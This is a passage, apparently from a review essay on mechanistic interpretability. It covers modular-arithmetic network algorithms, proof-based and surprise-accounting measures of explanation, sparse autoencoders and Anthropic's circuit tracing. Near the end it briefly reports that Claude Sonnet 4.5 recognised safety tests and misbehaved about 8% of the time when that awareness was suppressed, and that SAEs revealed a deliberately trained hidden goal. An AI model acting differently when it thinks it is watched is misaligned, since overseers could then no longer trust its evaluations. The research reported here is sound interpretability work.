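Sun and Toneva consider two accounts equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method generates variants of two networks by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the variants' internal activity is enough to tell the networks apart. They tested it on 600 small networks, each known to use one of six algorithms to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the four algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 on average against one another but 0.01 against the two based on counting.

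The method also distinguished GPT-2 from Pythia, two families of language models that earlier researchers had found to identify indirect objects in different ways. But it can only show that two networks probably work alike, not how either works. Its measure of similarity is also linear, which brings back, in a different place, the restriction that Sutter and colleagues removed.

### From an effect to a mechanism

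In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare how neuroscientists and interpretability researchers move from experiments to claims about mechanisms. They propose five principles, plus a preliminary one that applies to all five, which is that results depend on how researchers measure them. For example, patching can give different answers depending on how researchers corrupt the input and score the output.

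The first principle is to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. Someone who looks for important neurons may find some, but the explanation might lie in the activity of many neurons together. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still tell which task an animal was doing after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it.

The second is to separate information that is present from information that the system uses. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task. The first unit in the three-unit network is an extreme case, since it always contains the right number but the rest of the network doesn't use it.

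The third principle separates whether a part matters from what it does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt the bird's singing at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden change upsets other circuits that depend on the region, so the immediate effect doesn't show that the region itself produces the song. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what a part is supposed to do, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. Describing Jonas and Kording's transistors as "needed for Donkey Kong" would not meet the first requirement, because it doesn't say what operation they perform.

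The fourth principle is to find out how the parts depend on one another. Mice that are about to move show preparatory activity in a region on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before it was time to move. It took both experiments to show that each side can maintain the plan by itself and restore it in the other.

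The fifth is to look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and to reconsider what to study if something else turns out to be more stable. In several language models, the algorithm for a task stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. An explanation that named the components would have needed rewriting each time they changed.

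Hu and colleagues don't say how many of these steps a researcher must complete before relying on an explanation, and a single study may cover only some of them. They also don't limit the length of an explanation or of the translation behind it. A researcher could work through all five principles with a translation as flexible as Sutter's and find the same algorithm in every network, including untrained ones.

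## Small arithmetic networks whose algorithms have been worked out

Interpretability researchers have come closest to complete explanations with very small networks that do one simple task. The best-known example is a single-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. It has four attention heads, an MLP with 512 neurons, and about 226,000 weights in total. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it only on correct answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to get almost all the others right too.

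### Adding by going round a circle

On a clock face, adding hours means adding angles, and the count starts again after twelve, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network does something similar on a circle of 113 points. It turns a number a into the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. As a runs from 0 to 113, the angle makes k full turns. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle.

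The calculation has three steps:

1. Turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give every possible answer c, from 0 to 112, the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

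The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 becomes an angle of 70.1 degrees and 80 becomes 328.1 degrees, ignoring full turns. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The identities in step 2 give about 0.79 and 0.62, which are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. The number 17 has the same angle, so it scores 1.

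However, 9 and 25 score 0.998 at this frequency, almost the same as the correct answer, 17, which scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel everywhere else. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5, while 9 and 25 would score only about 1.4. The next-highest scores after 17 would be about 2.6, for 1 and 33.

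### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the weights that represent the input numbers. These weights rose and fell in waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced, with an error of less than 0.55%, the weights that connect the MLP's neurons to the 113 possible answers.

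The activations showed that the network carries out step 2. In the MLP's activity, the researchers found ten directions that should carry the cosines and sines of w(a + b). The trigonometric formulas accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity.

The account also implies that removing any of the five frequencies from the output should hurt the network's performance, while removing all the others should not. Both predictions were correct. Removing the others lowered the network's loss (a penalty for giving the right answer too low a probability) by 70%. When the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same. The loss was already tiny, so these percentages describe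 very small changes. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity made the network perform worse than random guessing.

The explanation also helped researchers study training. The network first memorised the sums it was trained on and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did without them. They found that the wave mechanism had started to form after about 1,400 passes. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Nobody could have seen these stages from test scores alone, although the researchers still could not predict when the jump would come.

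### A rival algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which changes with the input, and others had fixed attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, and that those with fixed attention used a different one. They named the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

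The Pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. The direction from the centre to this midpoint gives half the total angle, or points exactly the opposite way. Doubling the angle gives the right total in either case. This suits a network whose neurons turn negative numbers into zero, because pairs of them can easily compute absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply. The two methods give an answer c different scores:

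Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it creates a weakness. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Several circles with different frequencies help, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

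Both kinds of network got every sum right, so a test on held-out sums would not distinguish them, but an intervention did. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's input to a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula implies. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

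Zhong and colleagues then blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others used lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

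*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular layout a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with a wide range of settings, so the low share of circles they found may be partly due to unusual settings. But waves also appear in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them, along with the trigonometric identities, in a model that adds numbers shown as images and draws the answer.

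Other researchers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took all the neurons with a given frequency in one of the original Clock networks and examined them together. More than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc, the shape that the Pizza's midpoints form. The researchers found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, form a torus (a doughnut shape), which can be flattened into the disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single algorithm in both kinds of network, at a more abstract level.

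The first explanation was partly right about the network it came from, but it needed correcting when researchers looked at others. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly the same results with other depths, moduli and amounts of training data. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention, and a network with fixed attention did not cope with a single circle as the original did. A claim about how networks add, rather than about one trained network, needs evidence from a sample of networks that differ in the ways that might matter. It should also say which part of the explanation is supposed to carry over. The waves have carried over to many networks, but how networks combine them is still in dispute.

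### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The disagreement would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how much of a network an explanation covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

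Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but this takes a lot of calculation and requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should need less calculation to prove that it is accurate.

Each of these networks has one attention head and no MLP. The weight the head gives a number grows about 3.4 times with each increase of 1, so 40 gets about 40 times as much weight as 37. The network then copies the number with the most weight. A number's position in the list hardly matters.

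Gross and colleagues turned parts of this explanation into 102 proof strategies, each of which gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires, and counted the free parameters it leaves unexplained.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained parameters | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.9% |
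| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Best proof that also avoids checking combinations of three numbers | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row relies on how attention mixes numbers. If the network is right on certain inputs that repeat the same few numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

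The bounds fall because a proof must assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. In effect, it ablates the unexplained parts by setting them to the most damaging values. The bound therefore also measures faithfulness. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed.

The main obstacle was the accumulation of small, patternless errors. The attention weights come from multiplying several tables of numbers, and the simple pattern matches the product well. But when the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. For example, if 100 errors of 0.1 have random signs, their total will typically be about 1. In the worst case it is 10,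 and a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can rule out that the errors all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to modular addition and found a gap in the earlier explanations. Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons convert one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked the Pizza's MLP by running every input, which shows no understanding of the MLP by the proof standard.

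Yip and colleagues explained the MLP in Pizza networks as a way of estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and with enough neurons the total approaches

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

where the integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is proportional to the score that the network needs. In their main example, the real error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%. Without running every input, they could prove only that it was below a figure between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. The explanation is therefore informative, but much of the network's accuracy still depends on details it doesn't cover.

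They also explained why the network's outputs fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The neurons carry weaker waves at twice their main frequency, and these waves help with exactly the pairs of numbers that the Pizza algorithm handles badly.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded Gross and colleagues' work but doesn't expect proofs to succeed on large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof has to rule out every unlucky interaction between parts, including those unrelated to how the network works. Proving that something has no pattern is generally hard.

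ARC proposes assuming that there is no pattern until someone finds one. For example, to estimate how often 0 appears among the digits of π, someone can treat the digits as random and answer one time in ten. ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. For a network that finds the largest number, ARC's heuristic explanation came much closer to the network's real accuracy than the proved bounds did. But a heuristic explanation guarantees nothing, and someone may have to revise it when a new pattern is found.

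Without a proof, researchers need another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise left after it

Surprise within the explanation counts the coincidences described in the explanation, which are things that could easily have been otherwise. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

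ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

| What the explanation points out | Bits within | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
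| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so each takes one bit to specify. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND also takes one bit. But an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its own inputs, so each TRUE then takes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of places in the circuit, and each pair adds one bit to the explanation. The pattern makes the two halves somewhat more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. That gain alone is too small to justify the 15 bits. But combined with the last observation, which covers seven pairs of gates, the pattern means that the bottom half always gives the opposite result to the top half. One of the two is therefore always true, and so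 is the output.

Minimum description length also adds up bits, but the shortest description of these 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which takes only a few bits and fits any circuit that behaves this way. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and requires an explanation based on its gates, so it can be used to reject a short account, such as "add modulo 113", that matches only the outputs. Both methods share a weakness, because the number of bits in surprise accounting depends on what someone considers equally likely beforehand, much as the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

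ARC also gives a criterion for when an explanation is complete, which Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding and Lichtman's tests for brain circuits lack. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection, in bits, that produced the behaviour. ARC's researchers had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its exact opposite, so they knew there was no more structure to find, unless some had arisen by accident. For a trained network, the amount of selection is much harder to determine, and the number of bits in the weights gives only an upper limit.

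### A network with 432 parameters that nobody has fully explained

In January 2026, ARC described its *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the networks for finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. It makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000. The network chooses by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive factors a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct factor is larger. In the other two, it is reliable only if the factors are almost equal, and they match to within about one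 part in 2,048.

Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters takes 14 bits, checking which factor is larger in the four regions takes 4, and checking the two close matches takes 22, for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the amount of selection in training, and so regards the network as fully understood. The explanation can also be used to predict the error rate with a handful of calculations, whereas measuring it by trial would take tens of thousands of lists.

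The next network has 32 parameters, handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC believes that it more or less understands this network. Despite substantial effort, ARC does not understand the network with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers with 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time.

Part of this network's algorithm is understood. Suppose the network has read 1, 4, 2 and 6. One neuron holds roughly 4, the largest number before the latest one. Another holds roughly 2, the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. Other neurons combine these values to work out what the maximum would be if one particular number were missing. This helps find the second-largest number, because that number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out 9 gives a maximum of 7, while leaving out 3 or 7 still gives 9.

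ARC used this idea to hand-design a network that is right 99% of the time. But the design needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the two can't work in quite the same way. ARC has explained five of the 16. Most of the others have too many connections to separate cleanly, and the approximations get worse as the neurons get more complicated. So although ARC can describe a good way to do the task, it can't calculate from the weights how often the trained network fails.

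For practical purposes, ARC now sets an easier target than a complete explanation. It wants a method that estimates a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. ARC would consider even this a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a similar result for wide networks with random weights. This is an advance in estimating what networks do, but these networks are untrained and so have no learned algorithm to explain.

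### From small networks to large ones

Nanda and colleagues explained most of what a network with about 226,000 weights does, while ARC is stuck on one with 432. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The addition network is large for its task, but it repeats one simple pattern at five frequencies. The comparison makes it look a little easier to explain than it is, because Nanda and colleagues did not have to predict its error rate from its weights. Yip and colleagues' loose bounds suggest that this would have been difficult.

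These successes show that training can produce an orderly algorithm that people can find, even one they would not have thought of, but they took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. ARC's complete explanation of the ten-parameter network involves checking its regions almost one by one, and the number of regions can grow exponentially as a network gets deeper.

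Small networks can also be tested on every possible input. A computer can run all 12,769 sums in moments, so nobody needs an explanation to trust the addition network. Researchers can use the complete results to check whether an explanation is wrong or incomplete, as they did with the Clock and the Pizza. A large language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a similar mistake in an explanation of how it works could go unnoticed until the model received an unfamiliar kind of input.

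Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list. ARC argues that we therefore practically have to explain tiny networks that do such tasks before we can explain large models completely. This seems right, and it suggests that a complete explanation of a large model is far off. We might still be able to give useful answers to narrower questions without one, such as whether a model relies on a particular piece of information. But estimating accuracy is also a fairly narrow problem, and knowing what five of 16 neurons do was not enough to solve it.

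ARC wants an algorithm that automatically finds and uses the structure in a network, an approach it describes as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Such an algorithm could estimate how often a large model will fail without giving an explanation that people could follow.

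## Feature maps of large language models

Large language models have millions of times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not explain. Researchers who study them usually try to find out which features are active as a model processes a text and how those features lead to the next word, which is easier than calculating an error rate from the weights.

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Their main tool for separating the concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the activity of the network they want to understand.

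### Rewriting activity as a sum of features

Let x be the activations at one point in a network, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2. An SAE has a dictionary of D directions, usually far more than 768, and rewrites x as

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, or feature, and each z is its strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. A simple encoder calculates the strengths from x. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce

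loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, known as L0, but this number changes in jumps and training works by small adjustments, so they penalise their total strength instead.

This penalty also sets weak features to zero. Suppose x contains a single feature of strength s. The loss is smallest when z is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0.

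An SAE learns its features without concept labels. People or a language model then name each feature based on the passages in which it is most active.

### The cost of naming features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend who has the dictionary. The sender has to name the active features and give their strengths, which takes at most about

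L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each strength. The friend recovers the activations only approximately, so anyone comparing two SAEs this way should first fix how much error is acceptable.

One published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. Identifying each active feature takes 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so the description takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

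The formula shows why a larger dictionary can make descriptions longer. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the name of every active feature. For the GPT-2 SAE, this would be worthwhile only if the larger dictionary could reach the same accuracy with 62 active features instead of 65. At the extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, but naming it would take 1,999 bits. (The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits for this case. A reader of the online version of *Interpretability as Compression* questioned the figure, and one of the researchers confirmed that they had multiplied the 1,999 by seven. The formula adds the seven, which gives 2,006.)

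To find the best size in practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. An intermediate size gave the shortest descriptions, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Smaller dictionaries had features like dots and fragments, and needed many of them at once for each image. In larger dictionaries, the features looked like whole digits from the training images, so these SAEs had nearly memorised the data. The GPT-2 figures are only worked arithmetic, so they don't show which size is best for a language model.

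Counting bits can also help decide when a dictionary should have a separate entry for a combination of features. Suppose 10% of passages are in French and 10% are about cooking, independently of each other. Recording both facts takes 0.938 bits per passage on average. A dictionary with separate entries for "French cooking", "other French" and "other cooking" takes more, 0.954 bits. But it has fewer active features on average, so training an SAE for sparsity favours it. If most French passages were about cooking, so that 8% of all passages were both, the separate entries would take only 0.685 bits and would be worth having.

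Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A more complicated decoder might compress the activity further, but its features would interact, making them hard to read, like a zipped file. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical framework on the same two ideas, description length and parts that combine clearly.

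### Paying for the dictionary and the errors

The 1,405 bits do not include the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the sender needs to send it only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per token when the body of text is large enough. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also leaves it out. But this dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers and covers only one of GPT-2's 12 layers. Dictionaries of the same size for every layer would contain about 230 million numbers, more than the 124 million in GPT-2 itself, although they could still shorten a record of what the network does with a great deal of text.

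The SAE's reconstruction errors matter more. The GPT-2 SAE explains 93% of the variance in the activations. If the errors are spread evenly and follow a bell curve, as the activations do, storing an error takes about ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.9, fewer bits than storing the original number. Over 768 numbers this saves about 1,470 bits, but storing the features takes 1,405. By this rough estimate, using the features saves almost nothing if the exact activations are needed, and the large saving is available only when the missing 7% can be ignored.

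*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts all four parts of the description: the names of the active features, their strengths, the errors and the dictionary. The names take up the most space, so the paper tests features in small groups, where one name covers several directions. Such a group would suit a number that a network represents as a point on a circle, since that takes two directions. On DINOv3, a network for images, grouped features gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size tested, and groups of two to four directions worked best.

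*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* points out that even a fixed dictionary can give several descriptions of the same activity, with equal error and equally many active features. It proposes choosing the one with the shortest description length.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) gives a more optimistic view of large dictionaries. It compares an SAE to someone inventing a small vocabulary. With very few words, that person might define "sidewalktree", and then have to call a tree in a field a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". With a larger vocabulary, separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" work better. The paper proves that, for well-behaved data, dictionaries approximately recover more of the true features as they grow, starting with the most common. It also predicts that large enough SAEs will contain both general features and more specific versions of them.

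### From features to a graph

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

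The method starts with a replacement model, in which features replace the original model's MLPs. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss resembles an SAE's, except that the features have to reconstruct the MLPs' outputs. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for each token. Recording which features are active and how strongly takes about 7,500 bits per token by Ayonrinde's formula, with 7 bits for each strength.

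The replacement model is a rough substitute for the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the most likely next token from an 18-layer research model with that from its replacement, which had 10 million features. They used only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy predictions. The two models agreed in 50% of these cases. This figure shouldn't be applied to Haiku, which had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

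To study one prompt, the researchers then take these steps:

1. Run the original model and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.
2. Add error terms that make up the difference between the features and the original MLPs. For this prompt, the outputs now match exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. A contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its contributions. The result is an attribution graph.
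4. Prune the features and links that have little influence on the answer.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the results agree with the graph.

The error terms guarantee the exact match after step 2, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of links before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues show how much is lost in pruning the graph for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of important inputs that come from features rather than from errors or pruned parts.

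| Items kept in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph can also become shorter by becoming less faithful. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the graph whose features could write to only one layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The standard version replaces this chain with features in the first layer. The standard graph is much easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features really reinforce each other over several layers, it does not show it.

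### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by remembering a similar sentence or by working out the state first. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both lead to features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also bypasses Texas, so the model appears to use both methods at once.

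Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When the features that promote capitals were suppressed, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

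This is better evidence than a successful edit by ROME, because the graph implied which intermediate features would change and which would not. The researchers had also chosen the groups before measuring the effects.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In another test, Haiku had to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

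Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed earlier words in the new line to suit "habit". Changing the features at other tokens did not affect the final word. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the new line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because the replacement model lacks the relevant features or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

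### How good are the predictions?

The strongest predictive evidence comes from addition. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that finds its last digit. One feature on the second path responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature was also active in lists of scientific references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model could work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

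Other results were less consistent. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The researchers also found that they had mislabelled several features. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so they could check the labels by plotting when each feature was active. For example, they had labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for topics like refusals, where they can't plot every case.

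More systematic checks gave similar results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time and ranked the effects on later features. This ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the one implied by the graphs. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the version built for each prompt. The effects in the two models were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers until the effect sizes in the prompt-specific version could be badly wrong. Larger dictionaries made this worse.

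The intervention tests on chosen examples are less strict than they appear. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and tried several layers before using the one with the largest effect. Their technique also holds the features before that layer at the changed values, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

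The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Attention is one of the main obstacles. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When a request for malware was written in jumbled spelling, almost everything in the graph at the jumbled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

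Larger dictionaries also made some features too specific. Haiku completed 12 prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active for all of them, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. This doesn't fit easily with the prediction that large dictionaries contain general features as well as specific ones.

### Simpler methods on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then gave them lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes the decision.

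One task used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect something in a network's activity, such as a harmful request. The team had predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, because people could see what it relied on. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or making a model forget something.

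Steering with SAE features also worked no better than a simpler method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from the simpler method, which compared the model's activity on a single pair of prompts.

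One likely reason for these results is that an SAE learns whatever helps it reconstruct activity across a huge range of text, while a probe learns from examples of one specific thing and can use information that the SAE's reconstruction leaves out. Friedman and colleagues' simplified copies had the same weakness as the SAE.

DeepMind's account also gives reason to be cautious about the length test. The team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activity with a given number of active features, which is close to measuring description length. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how small the error had to be or what a better score would make possible. The team learned more from a few practical tasks.

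The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. SAEs helped researchers discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person, and uncover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model. When researchers already have a clear question, the team recommends building a data set to answer it and starting with prompts, probes or steering.

### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

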